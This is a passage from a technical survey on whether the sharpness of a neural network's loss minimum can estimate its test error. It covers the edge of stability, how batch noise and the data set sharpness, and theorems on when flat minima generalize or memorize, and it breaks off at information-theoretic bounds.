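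Knowing that the training algorithm is loss-stable doesn't make sharpness a good estimator of test error. Suppose we add a final step to training that rescales the layers of a rectifier network as Dinh and colleagues describe. The network's function stays the same, so the new procedure is exactly as loss-stable, and leaving out some examples estimates its test error equally well, but the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can be very different. Adaptive sharpness doesn't change under this rescaling, but loss stability doesn't imply that it tracks test error either. Stability guarantees that some accurate estimator exists, but showing that sharpness is one requires a separate argument.

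A restricted set of distributions can help much more, though Gastpar and colleagues stress in their 2025 work that an accurate learner for a collection of distributions doesn't by itself guarantee a tight bound on that collection. An accurate learner is enough if we also know how the inputs are distributed. Suppose a learner always has a test error of at most 1% on every distribution in the collection. To estimate another model's test error, we can train this learner on the same data, draw many new, unlabelled inputs from the known distribution, and count how often the two models disagree. The share of disagreements is within about 1 percentage point of the other model's test error. Theorem 3 doesn't conflict with this, because it applies only to collections that no algorithm can learn.

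The restriction has to come from somewhere other than the training data. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Of the $19^{16}$ functions that return 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11, exactly $19^{15}$ give each possible value at 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, which is a preference they bring to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues add that past problems can't fully justify such a preference, because generalizing from past problems to the next one raises the same question. An engineer might reasonably assume that new photographs resemble old ones, but an estimate of test error that relies on this assumption holds only as far as the assumption does.

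Whether sharpness can estimate the test error of networks trained with SGD also depends on which data distributions the estimator must cover. If SGD reaches the same sharpness on two distributions but the test errors differ substantially, an estimator based on sharpness alone will be wrong on at least one. For example, if the set includes CIFAR-10 with both its true and its random labels, the estimator must distinguish a 14% error from a 90% error. If the learning rate and batch size keep sharpness near the same value in both cases, no formula can recover both errors from that value, even if it works well on the true labels alone.

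## How SGD from random initialisation sets the sharpness

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum training can converge to. In practice, the sharpness often rises to this limit during training and stays there, and in those cases it depends more on the learning rate than on the data.

### The stability threshold

Plain gradient descent computes each step from all the training data, so it has no batch noise. Near a minimum $w^*$, the gradient is approximately $H(w - w^*)$, and a step with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

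$$w_{k+1} - w^* \approx (I - \alpha H)(w_k - w^*).$$

In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \alpha\lambda$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a curvature of 18, the multiplier is $-0.8$. The weights overshoot the minimum each time but land closer to it, and after ten steps about 11% of the distance remains. With a curvature of 22, the multiplier is $-1.2$, and after ten steps the distance is about six times as large.

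The distance grows whenever $\lambda > 2/\alpha$, so gradient descent can't settle at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds $2/\alpha$ unless it lands exactly on that minimum. With momentum at the common setting of 0.9, the threshold rises to $3.8/\alpha$ for the standard form and falls to about $1.36/\alpha$ for Nesterov's variant.

### Starting weights and step size in the two-weight network

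The network $f(x) = abx$ from the earlier example has minima of every sharpness from 2 upwards, all computing the same function. The starting weights and the learning rate determine which one training reaches.

Let $r = ab - 1$ be the error on the single training example. The gradient is $rb$ for the weight $a$ and $ra$ for the weight $b$. If the steps are very small, $a^2$ and $b^2$ both change at the rate $-2rab$, so their difference $c = a^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value. At a minimum $ab = 1$, and therefore

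$$(a^2+b^2)^2 = (a^2-b^2)^2 + 4a^2b^2 = c^2 + 4.$$

The sharpness at a minimum is $a^2 + b^2$, so training ends with a sharpness of $\sqrt{c^2+4}$. With larger steps, $c$ shrinks a little at every update:

$$c_{k+1} = (1 - \alpha^2 r_k^2)\,c_k.$$

| Starting weights | Very small steps | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,\ 0)$ | 4.47 | 4.42 | 2.61 |
| $(0.5,\ 0.3)$ | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

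All six runs end with the function $f(x) = x$ and the same test error. At a learning rate of 0.5, the sharpness threshold is 4, which rules out the minimum with sharpness 4.47. Starting from $(2, 0)$, the error has size 1 at each of the first three steps, so each step reduces $c$ by a quarter, and the weights end up at a much flatter minimum.

The starting point usually matters less with random initialisation. If both weights start as independent normal draws with mean zero, the standard deviation of $c$ is twice their variance. A weight standard deviation of 0.1 gives a typical $c$ of 0.02 and a final sharpness of 2.0001, while a weight standard deviation of 2 gives a typical $c$ of 8 and a final sharpness of about 8.2.

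### The edge of stability

In real networks the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches the threshold. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) documented this with full-batch gradient descent. One network in the paper had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, its sharpness rose to the threshold of 200. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the steepest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

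Classical theory suggests that training should diverge at this point, but the loss kept falling over long stretches, with short-term ups and downs, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold. This is called the **edge of stability**. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and kept rising until training was back at the edge.

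They also trained a larger image network, VGG, with steps so small that its sharpness never reached the threshold. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would take a learning rate under about 0.0009, which would make training impractically slow. They concluded that every reasonable learning rate leads to the edge of stability for standard networks on CIFAR-10.

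In 2023 Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained why training does not diverge when the sharpness passes $2/\alpha$. The bouncing grows until it is large enough for the third derivative of the loss to push the weights towards flatter regions. The sharpness then drops below the threshold, and the bouncing dies down. The two-weight network shows a simple version of this effect. Its error appears squared in the update for $c$, so overshooting in either direction makes the network flatter. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that gradient descent can converge while its sharpness stays very close to $2/\alpha$. For two-layer linear networks, *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that a cycle between two points emerges continuously as the learning rate passes the threshold.

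Lee and Lee (2026) give the most detailed account of when the learning rate controls the sharpness, in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using batches of 4,096 images and 200,000 steps per run. For each of ten optimizers, all variants of SGD with different kinds of momentum, they swept the learning rate from $10^{-7}$ up to values at which training broke down.

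After Lee and Lee adjusted the learning rate for the scale of the momentum, the curves of final sharpness against learning rate almost coincided across optimizers at low and medium rates. As the rate rose, final sharpness fell and then climbed, with a differently shaped curve for each architecture. At high rates, where training reaches the edge of stability, the optimizers' curves separated and sharpness became inversely proportional to the learning rate, with a constant that depends only on the optimizer. All three architectures therefore had the same sharpness at a given learning rate when trained with the same optimizer. This means sharpness gave almost no information about the network or its task at the edge, although it did below it. Lee and Lee add that the most effective learning happens at the edge, which is where an engineer would usually train.

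With cross-entropy loss, sharpness typically drops late in training, as Cohen and colleagues observed, because the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. A low final sharpness may therefore mean only that the network has fitted its training labels with high confidence, which networks can also do when the labels are random.

### What batch noise adds

Small batches make the final network flatter than the threshold requires. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity settles near $2/\alpha$ under SGD. They call it batch sharpness:

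$$\mathbb{E}_B\left[\frac{g_B^\top H_B\, g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\right],$$

where $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one random batch. It is the average curvature that SGD meets along its own steps. The ordinary sharpness, computed on the full training set, is generally lower. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that the full-batch value alone can mislead, because each step of SGD moves on the landscape of its own batch.

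Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived how far the full-batch sharpness falls below the threshold. Let $x$ be the displacement of the weights along the steepest direction and $y$ the sharpness minus $2/\alpha$. Batch noise $\zeta$ with variance $\tau^2$ enters each step:

$$x_{k+1} = -(1+\alpha y_k)\,x_k - \alpha\zeta_k.$$

Training pushes the sharpness up at some rate $p$, and the bouncing pushes it down at a rate $\frac{q}{2}x^2$, where $q$ measures how strongly sharpness responds to a change in the weights. These two effects balance when the average of $x^2$ is $2p/q$. The noise adds $\alpha^2\tau^2$ to $x^2$ at every step, so $x^2$ can stay level only if $y$ is negative enough to shrink it by the same amount. Solving for $y$ gives

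$$\text{sharpness} \approx \frac{2}{\alpha} - \frac{\alpha\, q\, \tau^2}{4p}.$$

The noise from a batch of $|B|$ examples has variance proportional to $1/|B|$, so the gap should also be proportional to $1/|B|$. Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, a learning rate of 0.01 (which gives a threshold of 200) and three to five random seeds.

| Network | Batch size | Sharpness | Below the full-batch run |
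|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all 5,000 | 207.8 | – |
| Fully connected | 1,000 | 207.4 | 0.2% |
| Fully connected | 50 | 190.8 | 8% |
| Convolutional | all 5,000 | 202 | – |
| Convolutional | 50 | 131 | 35% |

For the fully connected network, the gap shrank in proportion to $|B|^{-1.27}$, against the predicted $|B|^{-1}$, and a power law fitted the measurements well ($R^2 = 0.98$). The size of the gap predicted by the formula was not confirmed, because $p$ is hard to measure. Its measured value was negative at many points of the actual training path, although the theory needs it to be positive.

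Two other results from Liao and colleagues fit less well. The formula contains $\alpha$, so with everything else fixed the gap should grow with the learning rate, but it fell from 4.3 at a learning rate of 0.005 to 2.3 at 0.02. They attribute this to $p$ and $q$ changing with the learning rate. With batches of 100, batch sharpness was about 183, below both the threshold and the full-batch sharpness of about 200, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano found that batch sharpness is generally higher than full-batch sharpness.

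With cross-entropy loss, the same convolutional network never reached the edge. Its sharpness peaked at about 85 to 105 and fell to between 14 and 18, whatever the batch size.

### How data and depth move sharpness below the edge

Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, calculated how the data affect sharpness when the learning rate doesn't limit it. Their model is a linear network with a single unit in each hidden layer, of which the two-weight network is the smallest case. The data enter through a quantity they call **dataset difficulty**,

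$$Q = \sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$th singular value of the input matrix, which measures how strongly the inputs vary in one direction, and $d_i$ is the part of the labels that depends on that direction. $Q$ is large when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs barely vary.

For a network with $K$ layers of equal size in the weights, trained on $n$ examples with very small steps, the sharpness at the end of training is close to

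$$\hat S = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{n}\,Q^{(K-1)/K}.$$

The exact bounds contain a second term, which is tiny for realistic data. For two layers and 1,000 cat and dog photographs, it is about 0.15, while the main term is about 5,243. In the two-weight network, the two terms are equal and add up to 2, the sharpness at $(1, 1)$.

A small example shows what $Q$ measures. Take two nearly identical inputs, $(7.07, 0.71)$ and $(7.07, -0.71)$, and a two-layer network that starts from small, balanced weights. If both inputs have the label 1, then $Q$ is 0.02 and the final sharpness is about 14. If one label is 1 and the other is $-1$, then $Q$ is 2 and the final sharpness is about 71, because the network's output has to change a lot between two inputs that are close together. Random labels often force a network to separate similar inputs, so in this regime sharpness might help to detect random labels.

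A larger learning rate removes much of that signal. At 0.1, no minimum sharper than 20 is stable. The network with matching labels can still end at 14, but the one with opposite labels must end at 20 or below. The flattest minimum for the opposite labels has a sharpness of about 7, so that network could end flatter than the one with the easier, matching labels.

To test the formula on ordinary networks, Yoo and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three to five layers and widths of 512 to 2,048. They used two-class subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of house numbers and a collection of recorded spoken words, with 50 random subsets per setting. They simulated training with very small steps until the loss was almost zero. Across the 50 subsets, the correlation between predicted and measured sharpness ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 for linear networks and from 0.60 to 0.97 for nonlinear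 ones.

The predictions rank datasets well but can be far off in scale. The table gives averages for a three-layer tanh network of width 512, and the last column adds the limit that gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would impose.

| Training data | Predicted sharpness | Measured, very small steps | Threshold at learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cats and dogs | 283 | 248 | 200 |
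| 100 spoken words | 292 | 252 | 200 |
| 300 cats and dogs | 1,111 | 510 | 200 |
| 100 house numbers | 1,988 | 1,021 | 200 |

When the learning rate is very small, changing the data changes the sharpness by a factor of four. At a learning rate of 0.01, all four networks should reach the edge of stability and end with a sharpness near 200.

Depth affects sharpness as the formula predicts. With 300 images of cats and dogs, $Q$ is about 1.7, and the measured sharpness rose from 510 with three layers to 624 with five. With 100 images, $Q$ is about 0.22, and the sharpness fell from 248 to 231.

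The formula for $\hat S$ doesn't include the learning rate or batch size. Yoo and colleagues study the effect of these settings separately, using the difference between the squared sizes of the two layers' weights, which corresponds to $c$. They prove that a finite step changes this difference by an amount proportional to $\alpha^2$, and that batch noise adds a change proportional to $(n-|B|)/|B|$. With 1,000 examples, batch noise adds seven times as much with a batch of 125 as with a batch of 500. In their experiments, these changes moved training towards flatter minima, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully prove that SGD ends flatter than gradient descent.

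### When SGD prefers sharper minima

Batch noise can also make a network sharper. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* solves a model in which this happens. It is a linear network with several layers and several outputs, trained on labels that contain random noise. In the limit of small learning rates, SGD behaves as if it minimized the training loss plus

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\big[\|g_B\|^2\big].$$

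SGD reaches a minimum where the batch gradients are smallest. All such minima have the same sharpness, measured by the Hessian trace, so the starting weights don't affect the final sharpness.

If the noise is equally strong and independent in every output, the selected minimum is also the flattest. Otherwise it is sharper, and can be arbitrarily sharp. One experiment used a network with three layers and two outputs, whose label noise had standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. For that case the formula gives a trace of about 258 for the selected minimum, compared with 12 for the flattest.

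In the linear experiments, SGD with equal noise reached the predicted minimum, and unequal noise led to sharper solutions. Switching to full-batch gradient descent partway through stopped the sharpening, so the effect depends on batch noise. Rectifier networks, a recurrent network and a small transformer also became sharper as the noise became more unequal, though there was no exact prediction for these models. The theory assumes stable training with small steps, so it doesn't explain the edge of stability.

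In this model the data determine the sharpness completely, but datasets with the same sharpness can have different test errors. The trace depends only on the relative size of the noise across outputs. Multiplying all the noise by ten therefore leaves the trace unchanged, while the part of the squared test error that comes from noisy labels becomes a hundred times as large.

The same problem affects $Q$, the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a linear model can fit the labels. The handwritten-digit experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that this length is a poor predictor of test error.

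### How much information remains

If the learning rate held both networks in the running example at the same sharpness, any estimate based on sharpness alone would be the same for both. The best such estimate would be 52%, halfway between their test errors of 14% and 90%, and it would be off by 38 points for each network.

The measurements suggest that how much the data can affect sharpness depends heavily on the training settings. With squared error and large batches, the learning rate fixes sharpness almost entirely. Batches of 50 lowered it by 8% in one network and 35% in another, and the data could affect the size of this reduction through $p$, $q$ and $\tau^2$. But Liao and colleagues used a single dataset, so they couldn't measure how much the reduction varies with the labels. With very small steps, which few engineers use, the data have much more influence, as the fourfold range in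 the table shows.

As the learning rate shrinks, the sharpness threshold rises, and the data can again have more influence on the sharpness. Under the schedule of the running example, and ignoring momentum and batch noise, the threshold would start at 20 and reach about 3,400 after 100 passes through the data. By then it might no longer limit the sharpness, and the final value could depend on the labels. That would depend on how much the network was still changing at such small steps, and on how far the confidence effect of cross-entropy had already lowered its sharpness.

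Halving the learning rate doubles the sharpness at the edge of stability, so sharpness and test error can be correlated across networks trained at different learning rates simply because both depend on the learning rate. The learning rate would then predict the test error as well as the sharpness does, and measuring the sharpness would add no information.

At the edge, the largest eigenvalue stays near $2/\alpha$, but the direction it belongs to can still depend on the data. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network on 10,000 photographs of cars and trucks and measured how closely each image's gradient lined up with this direction, in which the loss curves most sharply. Before the edge, the alignment had almost no relation to how far the image lay from the average of its class (a rank correlation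 of $-0.11$). At the edge the correlation was 0.39, so the gradients of unusual images tended to line up more with it.

The threshold also lets the smaller eigenvalues vary below $2/\alpha$, so two networks at the edge can have different Hessian traces. Measures that use larger weight noise, such as the one that fitted best for Cheng and colleagues, can also differ because they depend on more than the curvature at a single point.

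## When flat minima provably have low test error

The learning rate limits the sharpness of any minimum where gradient descent can settle, and several theorems use that limit to bound test error. Rescaling can give one function many sharpness values, but this doesn't rule out such theorems, because rescaling can't lower sharpness without limit, even though it can raise it without limit. Suppose the label in the two-weight network is $c$ instead of 1. Every minimum then has $ab = c$ and a sharpness of $a^2 + b^2$, which is at least $2|c|$. At a learning rate of $\alpha$ the sharpness can't exceed $2/\alpha$, so the slope of the learned function can't exceed $1/\alpha$ in absolute value.

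Each function has a minimum sharpness over all the weights that compute it. Flatness guarantees a low test error if this minimum is much higher for networks that memorize their training examples than for networks that have learned the pattern. Theorists have proved that it is higher in some models and no higher in others.

### One input dimension

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied two-layer rectifier (ReLU) networks that take a single number as input and predict another:

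$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k \max(w_k x - b_k,\, 0) + \beta.$$

The graph of such a network consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, with at most one kink per neuron. The integral $\int |f''(x)|\,dx$ adds up the changes in slope at the kinks, so it is large for a graph that zigzags through noisy data.

For the squared loss $L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, the Hessian has two parts:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla^2 f(x_i).$$

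Rotem Mulayoff and colleagues had shown in 2021 that the largest eigenvalue of the first part is at least $1 + 2\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx$, where $g$ is a weight that depends on the training inputs. The second part vanishes if the network fits its data exactly. Qiao and colleagues proved that otherwise it lowers the largest eigenvalue by at most $2x_{\max}\sqrt{2L}$, where $x_{\max}$ is the size of the largest input (or 1, if that is greater). At a stable minimum $\lambda_{\max}(H) \le 2/\alpha$, and therefore

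$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{2} + x_{\max}\sqrt{2L}.$$

The weight $g$ is large in the middle of the data and falls towards zero at the edges, because a neuron that fires on few examples contributes little to the Hessian. If the inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, then $g$ is about 0.14 at 0 and about 0.00017 at 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1 and zero training loss, the slope can change by at most 68 at a kink at 0, but by at most 55,000 at a kink at 0.9.

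This prevents a stable network from memorizing noise. Suppose the inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise of size $\sigma$. A function that fits all $n$ labels must change its slope by roughly $\sigma n$ at most of the $n$ points, so the weighted integral grows as $\sigma n^2$. Gradient descent can settle at such a function only if the learning rate is at most of order $1/n^2$, however many neurons the network has. In this model, sharpness distinguishes a network that has fitted random labels from one that has found a smooth pattern.

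The bound on test error comes from counting functions. About $e^{1/\sqrt{\epsilon}}$ functions are enough to approximate, within $\epsilon$, every function whose total change in slope is bounded. Standard concentration inequalities bound the generalization gap of each of these approximating functions by about $\epsilon^{-1/4}n^{-1/2}$. Adding the approximation error $\epsilon$ and choosing $\epsilon = n^{-2/5}$ gives a gap of order $n^{-2/5}$. The proof covers only the part of the input range where $g$ isn't close to zero, such as the middle two-thirds if the inputs are uniform.

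If the trained network's loss is also no higher than the true function's, the squared distance between the network and the true function shrinks as $n^{-4/5}$. No method has a faster worst-case rate for functions of this kind. Qiao and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent gets the loss that low, although it did in their experiments. Raising the learning rate tightens the bound only up to a point, because at high enough rates no stable network can approximate the true function well.

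### Many input dimensions

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the argument to inputs with $d$ coordinates. Each neuron now fires on one side of a hyperplane with direction $u_k$ at a distance $t_k$ from the origin. The sum of slope changes becomes a **weighted path norm**, and stability limits it in the same way. For inputs of length at most $R$,

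$$\sum_k |v_k|\,\|w_k\|\; g(u_k, t_k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{2} + (R+1)\sqrt{2L}.$$

When the inputs are uniform in the unit ball, $g$ is proportional to $(1-|t|)^{d+2}$. In ten dimensions, a neuron whose hyperplane lies halfway to the surface can have weights about 4,000 times as large as one whose hyperplane passes through the centre and still contribute the same amount to the stability condition. Most of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, where the stability condition constrains the network only weakly. The outer tenth of the radius contains 65% of the ball's volume in ten dimensions and 99.5% in fifty.

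Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between test and training loss still goes to zero for every stable network, but their upper bound on the gap shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as much data. The sharpness ceiling has little effect on the bound, since $1/\alpha$ enters with an exponent of $d/(d^2+4d+3)$, which is 0.07 for $d = 10$. Raising the learning rate tenfold would lower the bound by at most about 15%.

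A matching negative result limits every rule that estimates test loss from the training data and the network, including rules based on sharpness. For any such rule, there is a distribution with uniform inputs on which its error for the worst stable network is, on average, at least a constant times $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. Halving this minimum error takes 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and 47 million times as much in fifty. For networks with small weights, which training with weight decay favours, the gap between training and test loss shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so 16 times as much data halves it.

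The negative result comes from neurons that activate only near the surface of the ball. In high dimensions, the surface contains exponentially many disjoint caps, and a neuron can activate on just one of them. Because $g$ is tiny near the surface, a stable network can have many such neurons with large outputs. A finite training set leaves many caps empty, and two networks that differ only on the empty caps agree on every training example but have different test losses.

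Gradient descent found networks of this kind. Liang and colleagues trained 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with a learning rate of 0.9 and noise of variance 1. The sharpness stayed near the threshold of 2.2, and each neuron fired on at most a tenth of the examples but kept large weights. The network memorized the noise, and its mean squared error was 1.105, about the variance of the noise. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, every neuron stayed active and the error was 0.055.

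### Data near low-dimensional sets

Real data such as photographs don't fill a ball. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of data keep the stability condition strong. They use the half-space depth of a point, which is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. In a ball, depth falls from 1/2 at the centre to 0 at the surface. If a neuron's hyperplane passes through a region of depth at least $T$, the neuron fires on at least a share $T$ of the data, so $g$ can't be tiny and stability limits the neuron's weights. Standard bounds for networks with small weights then apply in this deep region. For the shallow remainder, the proof multiplies the worst possible error by the probability of landing there. Choosing the $T$ that balances these two terms gives the final bound.

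Suppose the inputs lie in $J$ balls, each of dimension $m$, inside a larger space. Within a ball, a neuron's output varies only with the part of its weight vector that lies along the ball, so the number of ways to separate a few examples from the rest depends on $m$ and not on the dimension of the surrounding space. The gap between training and test error then shrinks as $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. In experiments with inputs on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate whether the surrounding space had 10 or 500 dimensions.

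At the opposite extreme, all the inputs lie on a sphere, where every point has depth 0, so a hyperplane can separate any single example from the rest. For any labels of size at most $D$, Liang and colleagues construct a network with at most $n$ neurons that fits them and whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most $1 + (D^2+2)/n$. With 50,000 examples and labels of $\pm 1$, this bound is 1.00006, so gradient descent can stay at this network for any learning rate up to just under 2, even if the labels are random. Low sharpness therefore doesn't prevent memorization on the sphere, as it does in one dimension.

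In 50 dimensions, the same training recipe fitted the noise when the inputs lay on a sphere (an error of 1.02 against a noise variance of 1) and mostly didn't when they lay on 20 lines (an error of 0.07). Real data seem to fall between these cases. On 30,000 handwritten digits, gradient descent resisted fitting the noise for tens of thousands of steps, but with Gaussian inputs and the same true function it fitted the noise quickly. The theorems cover only two-layer networks, and the one that guarantees low test error requires inputs that lie exactly in low-dimensional balls, which digits don't.

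### Multi-index models

A **multi-index model** is a data source whose labels depend on only a few directions of the input:

$$y = \sigma^*(\Theta^* x) + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ has $d$ coordinates, $\Theta^*$ picks out a small fixed number of directions, and $\sigma^*$ is an unknown function. If there is only one direction, theorists call it a single-index model. *Flatness and Generalization* proves that two-layer networks without bias terms (the thresholds $b_k$) generalize on such data if they are among the flattest that fit the training set. The inputs are Gaussian, the sample has about as many examples as input coordinates, and the measure of sharpness is the Hessian trace.

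The proof first removes the effect of rescaling by finding, for each network, the smallest trace that rescaling its neurons can reach. For rectifier units with unit-length input weights, this minimum is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. A network with $m$ neurons is then among the flattest only if its output is spread evenly across them, with every output weight of order $1/m$.

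An even spread keeps the network's average squared output at most slightly above the average squared signal. Because the network also fits the training labels, its outputs must correlate with the signal about as strongly as the signal does with itself. The squared error expands into these terms, which nearly cancel, so the test loss is small.

Networks whose input weights are nearly perpendicular to the true directions can also fit the training set, but their test loss is large. Rescaling can't make them flat. With rectifier units, their trace is at least about $\sqrt{n}$ times the minimum, or 100 times for 10,000 examples. An estimator based on sharpness would need this kind of separation.

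However, the guarantee for the flattest networks requires almost noiseless labels. The excess test loss shrinks as $n^{-\min(1/2,\,\epsilon_1,\,\epsilon_2)}$, where $\epsilon_1$ measures how closely a small network can match the true function and $\epsilon_2$ measures how small the label noise is. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 neurons, the best rate would require noise with a standard deviation of roughly one millionth, for a signal of size about 1. The paper's experiments held the input weights fixed and solved directly for the flattest output weights, so they don't show that SGD finds these networks. In the single-index experiments, the flattest solution generalized for every activation tested except ReLU.

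### Flattest networks that memorize

Adding bias terms can reverse the result. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, used inputs with $d$ coordinates that are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and labels equal to the product of the first two coordinates. They again measured sharpness by the Hessian trace, with mean squared error as the loss.

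A version of their memorizing network has one neuron for each training example $x_i$:

$$s\,\max\big(x_i^\top x - (d-1),\; 0\big).$$

The product $x_i^\top x$ equals $d$ when $x = x_i$ and is at most $d-2$ for any other input of this kind, so the neuron outputs $s$ on $x_i$ and zero on every other such input. An output weight of $y_i/s$ then gives the correct label.

For a network that fits its data exactly, the trace is $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i \|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2$. Only one neuron is active on each example. Its output weight contributes $s^2$ to the squared gradient, and its input weights and bias contribute $(d+1)/s^2$. The sum is smallest when $s^2 = \sqrt{d+1}$, which gives a trace of $4\sqrt{d+1}$. Wen and colleagues prove that no network of this type that fits the data can have a smaller trace.

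Another network reaches the same minimum with only four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two coordinates, such as $s\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1,\,0)$. This network labels every possible input correctly. The memorizing network outputs zero on every input outside the training set, which counts as a mistake. With $d = 30$ and 100 training examples, both networks fit the data perfectly and have a trace of 22.3, but the four-neuron network has a test error of zero and the memorizing network has a test error of almost 100%. An estimate based only on the trace and the training error would be the same for both, so it would be off by at least about 50 points for one of them.

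The minimum trace doesn't depend on the labels either. The memorizing network would fit random labels with a trace of 22.3 as well. The largest eigenvalue, which determines whether gradient descent can settle, is even lower for the memorizing network (about 0.22) than for the one that generalizes (roughly 3), because many examples share each neuron in the generalizing network.

Without bias terms, every neuron's hyperplane passes through the origin, so it can't separate one corner of the cube from the rest. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest networks then have a squared test error of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. They also trained each architecture with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes each step using the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Theory suggests that SAM reduces the trace when the batch size is 1. The results fall into three cases.

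| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest networks generalize? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes, for suitably complete training sets | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Bias terms and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

With bias terms, SAM reached much flatter minima than gradient descent with weight decay, but its accuracy on new inputs was far worse and began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data. With layer normalization, which rescales the hidden outputs to a fixed length for each input, SAM generalized almost perfectly. Networks that memorize the training data are equally flat in this setting, so something other than the sharpness value must have led SAM to a solution that generalizes.

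### Convex problems

The failure doesn't depend on neural networks. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) proved it for convex losses, which have no separate valleys, even when the loss is exactly zero everywhere within a radius $\rho$ of the minimum.

The construction builds on an older example in which each data point $z$ is a string of $2^n$ coin flips and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i z(i)\,w(i)^2$. A weight $w(i)$ adds to the loss only on data points where $z(i) = 1$. With $n$ training points, each coordinate is 0 in all of them with probability $2^{-n}$. Since there are $2^n$ coordinates, the probability that at least one is 0 throughout the training set is about 63%. Setting that coordinate's weight to 1 adds nothing to the training loss but raises the loss on half of all new data.

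To make this bad solution flat, Schliserman and colleagues subtract $\rho$ inside the loss and add one weight $w_0$ that every example penalizes:

$$f(w, z) = \frac{1}{2}\max\Big(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z(i)\,w(i)^2 + w_0^2}\; - \rho,\; 0\Big)^2.$$

The bad solution now has zero training loss throughout a ball of radius $\rho$. With $\rho = 1/2$, its average loss on new data is 1/16, half the largest loss that any weights of length at most 1 can have on a single example. The solution with $w_0 = \rho$ and all other weights zero lies on the edge of the flat region, so it counts as sharp, yet its loss on new data is zero. Other flat solutions, such as the one with all weights zero, do generalize, so flatness alone doesn't distinguish them from the bad one.

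An algorithm that seeks flat minima can still converge to one with high test error. Sharpness-aware gradient descent finds the point with the highest training loss within a radius $r$ of the current weights and updates the weights using the gradient there. Schliserman and colleagues repeat the construction in $T$ separate blocks of coordinates, so that each of $T$ steps moves the weights by about $\alpha(r-\rho)$ towards a bad solution in a new block. Because the steps are perpendicular, their squared lengths add, which gives a test loss of order $\alpha^2(r-\rho)^2T$. With a constant learning rate and $r = \rho + 1/\sqrt{T}$, the training loss goes to zero at a flat minimum while the test loss stays constant. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD reach a test loss of order $1/n$ in the same class of problems.

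These are worst cases, as Schliserman and colleagues stress. The number of weights is exponential in the number of examples, so 30 examples require more than a billion weights. The loss is also designed to make the algorithm fail, and the proof requires a search radius larger than the true flat radius. For practical networks, the result mainly shows that flatness can't be proved to imply low test error without assumptions about the data or the model.

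### Bounds that follow SGD

The theorems so far treat training as a ceiling on sharpness, but other proofs follow the random choices of SGD. **Information-theoretic bounds** limit the average gap by the mutual information $I(W;S)$ between the trained weights and the training set, which measures how much the weights reveal about the data:

$$\text{average gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2R^2\, I(W;S)}{n}}.$$

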